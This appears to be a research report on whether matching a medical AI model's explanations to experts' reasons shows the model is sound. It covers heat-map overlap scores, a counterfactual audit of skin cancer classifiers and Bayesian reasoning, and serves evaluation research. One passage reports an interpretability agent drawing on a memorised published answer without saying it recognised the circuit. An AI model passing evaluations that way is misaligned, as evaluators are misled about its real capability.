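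Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method has to fill in values for it. When inputs are correlated, the result depends heavily on how those values are chosen. In an invented example, a model ignores weight and gives a risk score of 10 to patients with high blood pressure and 0 to everyone else. Half the patients are overweight with high blood pressure, and the other half are neither, so the average score is 5. An overweight patient with high blood pressure scores 5 points above average, and SHAP divides those points between the two inputs.

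One way to fill in the inputs not yet revealed is to take them from patients who share the inputs already revealed. Once the patient's weight is known, the method uses only overweight patients. They all have high blood pressure, so the prediction rises by 5 points to 10. Whichever input comes first gets all 5 points, and each comes first in half the orders, so blood pressure and weight get 2.5 points each. A doctor who named only blood pressure would seem to disagree with the model, although both use only that factor.

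The method can instead draw the missing value from all patients, whatever their other inputs. Blood pressure then correctly gets all 5 points and weight gets none. But the method has to run the model on overweight patients with normal blood pressure, who don't appear in the data. This simple model handles them correctly, but a complex one might give almost any output for a kind of patient absent from its training data, and SHAP would average those outputs into its scores.

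### Changing a factor and running the model again

The most direct way to find which factors a model uses is to give it a case and an altered version of that case, called a counterfactual, and compare the two outputs. DeGrave describes a test of a skin cancer system approved for use in Europe. Researchers ran the system on images of patients' skin before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use, and found that it relied partly on the ink.

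Such a test can mislead if the alteration changes more than the factor being tested. If a researcher edits a tumour out of an X-ray and leaves a blur, the model may be reacting to the blur. The researcher also has to decide what to hold constant. *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that read eye scans and write out their reasoning, replaces the scan with a plain grey image but keeps the written reasoning the same. This measures the scan's direct effect on the answer but misses any effect it had through the reasoning.

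A more basic limit is that researchers can alter only what they think of altering. For example, they won't test whether a model relies on surgical ink unless they already suspect that it might.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues got around this limit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (May 2023). They had a second AI model work out which alterations mattered, then asked dermatologists to describe them. A journal published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

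The researchers examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Two were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model whose developers had compared it with dermatologists, and ModelDerm was an early version of a system later approved in Europe. The fifth was a smaller copy of the model that won a 2020 competition. None performed satisfactorily on a set of 282 images not used in their training.

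DeGrave and colleagues had first tried heat maps, but these were a poor fit. Many of the things dermatologists look for, such as dark pigment and the number of colours, occupy the same part of the image, and others, such as the colour of the lighting, affect the whole image.

They then trained an image generator for each classifier, once on photographs from ordinary cameras and once on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each generator learned to redraw an image so that the classifier would give a chosen answer. Its training minimised

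$$L = \lambda_{1} L_{\text{realism}} + \lambda_{2} L_{\text{similarity}} + \lambda_{3} L_{\text{answer}}$$

The first term penalised pictures that another network could tell from real ones, the second penalised differences from the original, and the third penalised pictures that did not get the chosen answer from the classifier. The $\lambda$ values set how much each term counted. The researchers changed an earlier version of the method so that the generator was not rewarded for changes that did not affect the classifier. They also reduced the weight on similarity from 100 to 3 so that people could see the changes.

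For each of five classifiers, the generator made two versions of every original image, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws, and the researchers kept only originals that had produced usable pairs for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, which gave 960 pairs in total.

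The same two dermatologists then examined the pairs separately, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had called malignant. They judged which version looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for use with the remaining pairs, though the dermatologists could still add new descriptions.

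| Difference between the two versions | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker growth | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | A sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the growth | Usually towards malignant | A sign of melanoma |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | A sign of melanoma |
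| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | In no established guideline, though they may reflect sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in photographs | No established use found |
| Pinker image | Depended on the classifier | No established use found |

A darker growth was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists recorded it in most pairs. In ordinary photographs, the second most common was darker surrounding skin, which moved the classifiers' predictions towards malignant. This was most noticeable for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, but either could make them less accurate for people with dark skin.

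The classifiers and the dermatologists generally agreed about which version looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, whose agreement with the dermatologists was worse than chance on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. Scanoma agreed with them best on both kinds of image, but other classifiers were more accurate, so an evaluator who chose a classifier by its agreement with dermatologists would have passed over more accurate ones.

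A generator can change several things at once, so the researchers checked one of their findings directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 images in the dermoscopic collection and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the altered pairs had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could not test most of the other differences this way because there was no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network, for instance, without altering anything else.

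The audit shows the direction of a factor's effect better than its size. The dermatologists might record a difference often because the classifier is sensitive to it, because it is relevant to many images, or because it is easy to see. They also could not record patterns they did not notice or had no words for. But the audit could find factors nobody had suspected, and the dermatologists did not know the classifier's answer when they looked. The radiologists in Triqui and Kaid-Slimane's breast density study, by contrast, were judging maps that the researchers had presented as the model's explanation.

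In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior authors, suggested that a classifier could learn to associate hair with cancer if many of the melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin. That would explain only some of the results, because hair usually had the opposite effect in dermoscopic images.

Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar approach to generating altered eye photographs and chest X-rays. A 2026 study, *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, examined the use of altered X-rays in teaching and tested whether medical students and doctors could tell them from real ones. If doctors could do so easily, the alterations might contain flaws that could also affect a model's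 output.

### Agreement scores and their chance levels

Once researchers have a model's heat map and a region that an expert considers important, they often measure how far the two overlap. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A score of 1 means the regions are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. But chance alone gives a score well above 0. If each region covers 30% of the image and their positions are unrelated, they will share about 9% of the image (0.3 × 0.3) and together cover about 51%, for an IoU of about 0.18.

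Most medical images have the important part near the middle, which raises the chance level further. If both regions fall at random within the central half of the image and each covers 60% of that half, they share about 18% of the whole image and together cover about 42%, so the IoU is about 0.43. A model could reach this score by learning only that the middle of the image matters.

Some researchers instead report the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If $J$ is the IoU, the Dice score is $2J/(1+J)$, so it is never lower than the IoU. An IoU of 0.73 on one image corresponds to a Dice score of 0.84. If a paper reported an average IoU of 0.73 and an average Dice score of 0.68 for the same maps, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

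Researchers can estimate the chance level from their own data by comparing each heat map with the region an expert marked on a different patient's image. Any agreement that remains is unrelated to the individual patient.

Chance levels affect how to interpret the results in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* (Duong, Johny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tracked the eye movements of 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians looking at 16 photographs, ten of people with genetic conditions and six of unaffected people. They also trained a classifier on photographs of this kind and made occlusion maps showing which parts of an image affected the classifier's answers. To make the comparison fair, they trimmed each map to cover as much of the image as the clinicians' gaze did.

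The average IoU between the maps and the gaze of clinicians who had recognised that the person had a condition was 0.15. Two randomly placed regions would reach this score if each covered about 26% of the image, so whether 0.15 is better than chance depends on how large the regions were. The classifier still told affected from unaffected people without error and labelled 13 of the 16 photographs correctly, so a model can be highly accurate, at least on a small test, even when its maps overlap little with experts' gaze.

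The gaze of successful clinicians overlapped much more with that of successful non-clinicians, with an IoU of 0.47. This comparison covered more photographs and the researchers did not match the areas, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The classifier's maps also showed what led it to identify a particular condition, whereas clinicians counted as successful if they recognised that the person had some condition. Gaze measures attention, and what Harries's family doctors attended to was a poor guide to what influenced their judgements.

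#### The pointing game

The pointing game is a simpler score that measures how often the brightest point on a heat map falls inside the region an expert marked. A random point would score 0.05 on average if the region covers 5% of the image and 0.40 if it covers 40%. As with overlap, the chance level is higher if the important regions tend to be in the same place across images.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on explanations for models that read mammograms. In the one study devoted to testing heat maps, three versions of Grad-CAM scored 0.41, 0.30 and 0.35 against boxes radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. The scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only cancers the model had correctly identified. Even the best method missed the box in 59% of those cases. The score doesn't show whether the model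 used something outside the box or the map misrepresented what the model used.

A box around a tumour is also the wrong standard for some models. The review describes a study of a model that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer. When the cancer was less than about a year away, the model seemed to rely on small areas, as a model for detecting tumours would. For cancers more than three years away, it seemed to rely on general characteristics of the breast. There may be no tumour to mark so long before a diagnosis, so a low score against a radiologist's box would be weak evidence that the model was unsound.

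In another study in the review, a model's accuracy on some tasks fell at other hospitals, even though its explanations still highlighted the relevant parts of abnormalities. Agreement with experts about where to look therefore did not ensure that the model stayed accurate.

Pesapane and colleagues found only 14 studies that met their criteria. Five relied entirely on whether the explanations looked plausible. Seven measured the quality of explanations on the researchers' own data, and two tested explanations on data from elsewhere. None tested whether explanations changed how well radiologists read mammograms.

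#### Rank correlation

If the factors have names, researchers can rank them by importance to the model and to the expert and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of factors and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of factor $i$. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. With few factors, though, high scores are common by chance. Four factors can come in 24 orders, and four of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so an unrelated ranking would score that highly one time in six. With ten factors, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

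The choice of factors also affects the correlation. If a list for predicting heart disease includes shoe size and favourite colour, almost any model and any doctor will rank them last, which raises the correlation without showing that the two agree about anything difficult. A ranking by someone with no medical training is a better baseline than chance, and is similar to the observer comparison for human judges.

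### Tests with a known answer

To tell an inaccurate method from a model that differs from the expert, researchers need models whose factors they already know.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules. Each model read a description containing ten facts, about a car for example, and answered yes or no using a rule based on one to four of those facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their answers truthfully, some to cite facts that the rule did not use, and some to give no explanation.

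A more capable language model then tried to work out each rule from ten of the small model's answers, sometimes with the output of one other tool. The researchers tested how well its proposed rule predicted the small model's answers to 90 new descriptions.

| Information in addition to the ten answers | No explanation training | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
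| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The small model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a more elaborate gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

When explanations were absent or false, gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools that examined the models' internal calculations gave no reliable benefit. For rules that used four facts, even relevance patching reached only 61%, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 50% to 60% of the time. Relevance patching was better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the exact rule.

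Zhong and colleagues also investigated why most of the tools failed. One tool translates a model's internal states into words. Which fact it was scoring explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The first tool therefore tended to give the same facts high scores whatever rule the model followed. If an expert would name those same facts, the model would appear to agree with the expert whether or not it did.

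These were small models with simple rules and clearly labelled facts. Zhong and colleagues expect real models to be harder to explain, so a method that does well on this test may still fail on a medical classifier. Poor results are more informative because the test conditions were favourable.

### What explanations do to confidence

Researchers often present explanations as a way to make people trust a model, though greater trust helps patients only if the model is reliable. For example, Ahmed, Neogi and colleagues (2025), in *A triple pronged approach for ulcerative colitis severity classification*, trained models to grade bowel inflammation from images and reached 93% accuracy with their best combination. They say SHAP makes the models easier to interpret, "thereby fostering clinical trust".

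An AI system's explanations can improve experts' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with AI help. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher when the system gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms than when it gave none.

Lukassen and colleagues found no such benefit from explanations of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. They had language models turn SHAP scores into short written explanations, then asked language models, standing in for human readers, to judge how far each forecast was from the actual use. The judging models all received the SHAP scores, along with either the explanation written for that forecast, one written for a different week, or no explanation.

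The readers were right 48% of the time with the right explanation, 46% with the wrong one and 45% with none, but these differences were not statistically significant. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81 respectively. The right explanation raised confidence significantly compared with none. The increase from the wrong explanation narrowly missed significance (p = .051), but the two explanations did not differ significantly. This suggests that the presence of an explanation mattered more than its content, although the effect was small and human readers might respond differently.

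In another experiment, the researchers fed the forecasting model false figures for past electricity use, so that its forecasts were unreliable. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a written explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations accurately described how the model calculated its forecasts from the false figures, and these fluent accounts seem to have made the forecasts look more reasonable.

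## When agreement between model and expert raises confidence

When the factors in a model's explanation match those an expert says matter, the match is evidence that the model is sound only if an unsound model would have been less likely to produce it. If most unsound models would also have matched the expert, an evaluator learns very little from even a close match.

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. If $S$ means that the model is sound and $A$ means that its explanation agrees with the expert's reasons, then

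$$\frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(\text{not } S \mid A)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(A \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The left side is the odds that the model is sound after the evaluator has seen the agreement. These odds equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely agreement is if the model is sound than if it is unsound.

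In a hypothetical case, an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is sound. If sound models agree with the expert 80% of the time and unsound models 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4, and agreement raises the probability of soundness from 0.50 to 0.80. If unsound models agree 70% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.14 and the probability rises to 0.53. The evaluator sees the same agreement in both cases, so its value as evidence depends on how often unsound models agree with the expert. Most studies, including Triqui and Kaid-Slimane's breast density study, never estimate that rate.

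The pneumonia example from the start of this report shows how the agreement rate for unsound models could reach 70%. The evaluator thinks the model may be sound, may rely on the contrast typical of portable X-ray machines, or may have some other flaw. The white patch and the lung's contrast are in the same place, so a heat map would agree with the radiologist equally often whether the model used the patch or the contrast.

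| What the model relies on | Probability beforehand | Chance of agreement | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that will keep predicting pneumonia (sound) | .50 | .80 | .53 |
| Contrast of portable machines | .40 | .80 | .43 |
| Some other shortcut | .10 | .30 | .04 |

Agreement makes other shortcuts less likely, but it does nothing to separate the sound model from the one that relies on contrast.

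### Shared sources

A shared source, such as a textbook or a guideline, can make a model and an expert agree without either confirming the other. Training a model on experts' labels can have the same effect. If the nurses in Yang and Thompson's study had labelled a model's training data, the model would probably have learned to give temperature too much weight, as they did, and its reasons would have seemed familiar to them.

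Consulting more experts adds little confidence if they all learned from the same source. If two experts' opinions were independent and each agreement had a likelihood ratio of 4, together they would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.94. But if both experts learned the same list of signs from the same textbook, the second would have named those signs anyway, and the probability would stay close to the 0.80 reached after the first expert agreed. The same applies to consulting more models. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three families of language models diagnosed pupils' difficulties from maths tutoring conversations. They agreed with each other more than with the human consensus and shared systematic errors.

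#### Disability assessments

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. All of them read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, rated how well each person functioned, and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term help from someone else. In Poland, this decision affects what support a family receives.

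Physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but physicians granted support in an average of 3.67 of their ten cases and psychologists in 5.35. The models' average was 3.57. The researchers treat this as close to the physicians' average, which is right only if the models' average is also out of ten. Each model judged two versions of every case, 20 in all. If its average is out of 20, the models granted support about half as often as physicians.

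The groups also gave different reasons. Under Polish rules, the decision depends on whether people can meet their "basic life needs" without help. Most physicians took the phrase to mean physical functioning and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking, whereas most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs. Most of the models defined it as most physicians did. An evaluator would therefore conclude that these models used the right factors if the comparison group were physicians, but that they missed some if it were psychologists, and neither comparison would show which reading of the rules is right.

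Wodziński and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed the medical view from the text they learned from or in later training, but they did not test this. The models' definitions also list only the factors they stated, which may differ from the factors they used. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, included communication in its definition, but how often it granted support did not reflect this.

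The researchers also report that neither the experts' nor the models' ratings of functioning were significantly related to their decisions about support, and they conclude that the models share the experts' inconsistency. If so, a model could agree with experts partly because it decides as inconsistently as they do. However, the researchers appear to have compared each respondent's ratings with the number of times that respondent granted support. This test could show no relationship even if every expert always supported the people they rated lowest, if some experts rated everyone more generously than others did. The samples were also small, with 35 experts and three runs of each model, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

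#### Interpretability agents

A shared source is easier to identify when the model can repeat it from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that try to explain how other AI models work. The study used six circuits (groups of components that together perform one task inside a language model) for which human researchers had already published explanations.

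The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments on each component and described what the component did. A second language model then checked whether this matched the published description. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that could not design its own experiments.

The researchers then asked Claude about the best-known circuit without giving it any experimental results. This circuit works out, for example, that if John and Mary go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, that person is Mary. Claude listed the circuit's components and what each one did, so it had evidently memorised the published explanation. For at least one other circuit, it could guess roughly the published answer. These problems were easy to miss because during the experiments the agent did not mention recognising the circuit, rarely used the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes.

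Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the results for the memorised circuit to test whether the agent was using its experiments at all. Performance hardly changed until scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mix, then fell sharply, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Its good performance with moderately scrambled data could have come from memory or from seeing the pattern despite the noise.

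Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. One paper labelled a component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 new texts, it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored better than one that described this behaviour accurately.

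The researchers propose a check that needs no human explanation. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how well each grouping put similar components together, from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The published groupings therefore reflected real similarities between components, even though some of the labels were questionable. In four of the five circuits, the agent's better-scoring groupings tended to be closer to the published ones. The exception was the circuit with the doubtful "previous-token" component.

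### Explanations selected or trained to please experts

Developers can often choose between several ways of explaining a model. Suppose a developer tries five methods and reports whichever one experts like best. Each method has a 20% chance of matching the expert's reasons if the model is unsound, and an 80% chance if it is sound. If these chances were independent, at least one method would match for 67% of unsound models ($1 - 0.8^5$) and for nearly all sound ones. Agreement would then raise a 50% probability that the model is sound to only 60%. Trying several methods probably weakens the evidence less than this in practice, because different methods tend to give related results for the same model. But readers can allow for the effect only if the developer reports how many methods they tried.

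Developers can also train a model to give the expert's reasons. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced an influential way to do this. An expert marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the last keeps the model's own weights small. The middle term is

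$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is the value of pixel $d$ in example $n$, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$ for that example. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked the pixel irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term penalises the model whenever a small change to a marked pixel would change its output.

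Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained in the usual way got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. When the researchers penalised sensitivity to the squares, accuracy recovered to about the normal level.

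The method worked well here, but the researchers had added the shortcut themselves, so they knew exactly what to penalise. They state that the method assumes changing a faithful explanation should change the model's behaviour. Researchers now apply similar training to medical images. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, for example, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) train networks to produce Grad-CAM heat maps that fall on clinically meaningful regions.

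Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether such training changes what a model uses or only what its explanations highlight. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, added one of three shortcuts, and trained networks to identify the clothing. The shortcuts were a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tended to go with a type of clothing, and a colour tint over the whole image. The main test used images in which the shortcut no longer matched the clothing.

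Two of their training methods targeted the network's explanations, rewarding heat maps that fell on the clothing or penalising those that fell elsewhere. They increased the share of the heat map on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method added copies of the training images with everything but the clothing removed. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the heat maps less.

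The researchers also tested the networks on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut. The method that removed everything except the clothing most reliably shifted the networks towards using the clothing. It worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, as with the coloured square, and less well with the tint, because cutting out the background left the tint on the clothing.

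In one case, a combination of methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the clothing and moved the heat maps towards it, but the heat maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heat maps had moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had, and so hid the network's remaining reliance on the shortcut. They relate their findings to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. They still think this kind of training can be useful, especially when the reasons reflect what causes the outcome.

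Training a model to match experts' reasons can make it more likely to be sound but make its later agreement with experts less informative, because most models trained this way will agree with the expert, including those that still use a shortcut. The developer needs a different test, such as accuracy on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Vague factors and easy cases

Agreement is also weaker evidence when an expert's list is so long or general that almost any model would match it. Suppose a model uses three of ten available factors. If the expert names eight of the ten, a model that picked its three at random would have a 47% chance of using only factors on the expert's list. If the expert names only three, the chance is less than 1%. Nearly all the students in Summers's study said they had used every available cue, so their lists would have matched any model.

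General descriptions have the same effect. "The texture of the lung" could mean a sign of disease or the grain that a particular scanner leaves in an image, so a model and an expert can both cite it while referring to different things, just as large regions on a heat map can overlap by chance. A factor's direction matters too, as the Swedish doctors' differences over smoking showed. An unsound model is much more likely to fail the prediction "the model's estimate of risk should rise if the patient smokes" than "the model should consider smoking".

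How much confidence agreement adds also depends on which cases are used. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how people and language models classified texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time where the models mostly agreed, but 60% of the time where the models disagreed. High agreement between a model and an expert may therefore show mainly that the cases were easy. Hard cases are not automatically better, since experts may disagree about the right answer. The most informative cases are those where the factors the expert cites lead to a different answer from the shortcut the model is suspected of using.

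### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement raises confidence much more when researchers have independent evidence that the expert's stated factors predict the outcome. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about AI in education, similarly recommends checking whether labels predict a related outside measure, as well as whether the people who assigned them agree. It also warns against relying on the predictive check alone.

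Even a confabulated reason can be a good standard if there is evidence that the factor it names predicts the outcome. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia because of a referral note but sincerely believes that a white patch on the X-ray led to the diagnosis. A later study follows patients with and without such patches and finds that the patch predicts pneumonia in many hospitals. A model that relies on the patch is then using a predictive factor, even though the radiologist was wrong about their own thinking. The radiologist's explanation was useful because it suggested a factor worth studying. The rule for sexing chicks was useful for the same reason.

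Conversely, if a nurse accurately reports relying heavily on temperature, a model that agrees with the nurse is relying on a poor factor.

Without such a study, the expert's record can supply some of the missing evidence, as long as researchers have compared the expert's statements with the expert's judgements. A doctor's record, for example, is evidence that the doctor's stated weights work only if the doctor is accurate and those weights are close to the ones fitted to the doctor's decisions. If both are true, a model that uses similar weights should also work on similar patients.

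Agreement is also more informative when explicit rules define the correct answer. If a law grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, income is the right factor by definition, and an official who knows the law can state it accurately. A model might still use postcode as a substitute for income, so the evaluator would have to check that the model's explanation is faithful. Written rules help less when experts interpret them differently, as in the Polish disability assessment, where physicians and psychologists disagree about what the rule's central phrase means.

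Agreement is stronger evidence once the evaluator has ruled out the most likely shortcut. In the pneumonia example, the evaluator could change the contrast of the X-rays and run the model again. If the answers stay the same, and if this test would always catch a model that relies on contrast, the evaluator can remove that row of the table. The probability that the model is sound then rises from 0.53 to 0.93. The contrast test alone would have raised it from 0.50 to 0.83, so most of the increase comes from the test. Agreement adds the rest, because the only remaining alternatives are models with other shortcuts, which agree with the radiologist much less often than sound models do.

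### Stronger ways to compare models with experts

A comparison is more informative if unsound models are unlikely to pass it. Evaluators can, for example, give the expert and the model the same altered cases, which avoids relying on either one's explanation.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, compared radiologists with neural networks on 720 breast screening exams. They prepared nine versions of each exam, ranging from the original to a severely blurred one. Ten radiologists each read every exam once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, and said whether each breast had cancer. The neural networks processed all nine versions of every exam.

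Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks less accurate on cancers that appeared as tiny calcium deposits. On soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks less accurate but had almost no effect on the radiologists. The networks must therefore have been using fine detail that the radiologists did not need. Networks didn't need that detail either, since those trained on blurred images separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks did.

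The researchers then asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious areas on each image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked areas affected the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks relied on was therefore in places the radiologists had not considered most suspicious.

If Makino and colleagues had analysed soft tissue lesions and calcium deposits together, the radiologists and networks would have appeared to respond similarly to blurring. Evaluators therefore need to compare experts and models separately for each type of case that experts diagnose in a different way. But the study had only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, and similar responses to blurring do not prove that people and networks use the same features. Both could need fine detail to detect calcium deposits but rely on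 different details.

#### Comparing weights fitted to decisions

Evaluators can also compare how much weight different values carry in the expert's decisions and in the model's. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians the same 50 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values. The four values were autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing the interests of the individual and the public).

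They recorded whether each recommendation promoted a value (+1), violated it (−1) or did neither (0). They then fitted the equation

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_{v} w_v \Delta_{i,v}$$

Here $p_i$ is how often a model or group of physicians chose the first recommendation in case $i$, $\Delta_{i,v}$ is the first recommendation's score on value $v$ minus the second's, and $w_v$ is the weight of that value. For example, if the first recommendation promotes autonomy and the second violates it, the difference is 2. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%, so equal priority for all four values would be 25% each.

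As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Eight of the models were no further from the group's priorities than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. These versions are no longer current, so the figures are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging today's models.

This difference would have been hard to find from the models' written explanations, which on average mentioned 86% of the relevant values, including those that favoured the recommendation the model had rejected. A physician reading them could easily have concluded that autonomy mattered to a model's choices when it had little effect on them.

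This comparison measures whether models share physicians' priorities, not whether those priorities are right. It is also a fairly easy test to pass because the physicians disagreed so much. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation won more than 70% of their votes. The results also depend on how the researchers scored each recommendation. When eight other physicians rescored the recommendations, the ranking of models by distance from the physicians remained fairly stable. But only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority, and only two kept the same full order of priorities.

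#### Controls for guessing and persuasion

The causal theory controls that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for experts can be adapted for models. Before anyone sees the model's explanation, an evaluator would ask two people which factors should matter: the expert, and someone without the expert's training who has read only a general description of the task. If the model's factors match both lists equally well, the agreement may reflect common assumptions and is little evidence that the model has learned what the expert knows.

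An even more useful control is to build models known to be unsound and compare them with the expert in the same way. This estimates how often unsound models agree with the expert, which is the missing rate in the likelihood ratio. Suppose an evaluator trains 20 models to use various shortcuts and finds that 14 agree with the expert. The estimated rate is 0.70, so agreement is almost no evidence of soundness if sound models agree 80% of the time. With only 20 models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.85. The shortcuts also need to resemble those that real models learn, because a model that relies on a bright square in the corner may be much easier to catch than one that relies on scanner contrast.

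Reviewers should not know which explanations are real. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, recommend independent experts, blinded reviews and negative controls, meaning explanations that reviewers ought to reject. For example, an evaluator could mix the model's real heat maps with maps from another patient, from an untrained network and from a network that uses a known shortcut. If radiologists approve of all four kinds equally often, their approval is not evidence about the model.

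As an example of good practice, Sanchez and Yu describe research on genes that affect a disease that thickens the heart muscle. A statistical method ranked possible interactions between genes. Biologists then reviewed the highest-ranked interactions mixed with some from the middle of the ranking and some chosen at random, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five findings the method had suggested.

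The experiments tested the genes themselves, so they are stronger evidence than the biologists' approval. But five is a small number, and Sanchez and Yu do not report how many of the randomly chosen interactions would have passed the same experiments. Yu also helped develop the method, so the assessment is not independent.

### Shortcuts that never fail a test

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would not establish that the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts. Accuracy measures how well the model's answers match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model's inner structure matches the causes of the outcome. The argument therefore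 seems to threaten any attempt to confirm a model's reasons.

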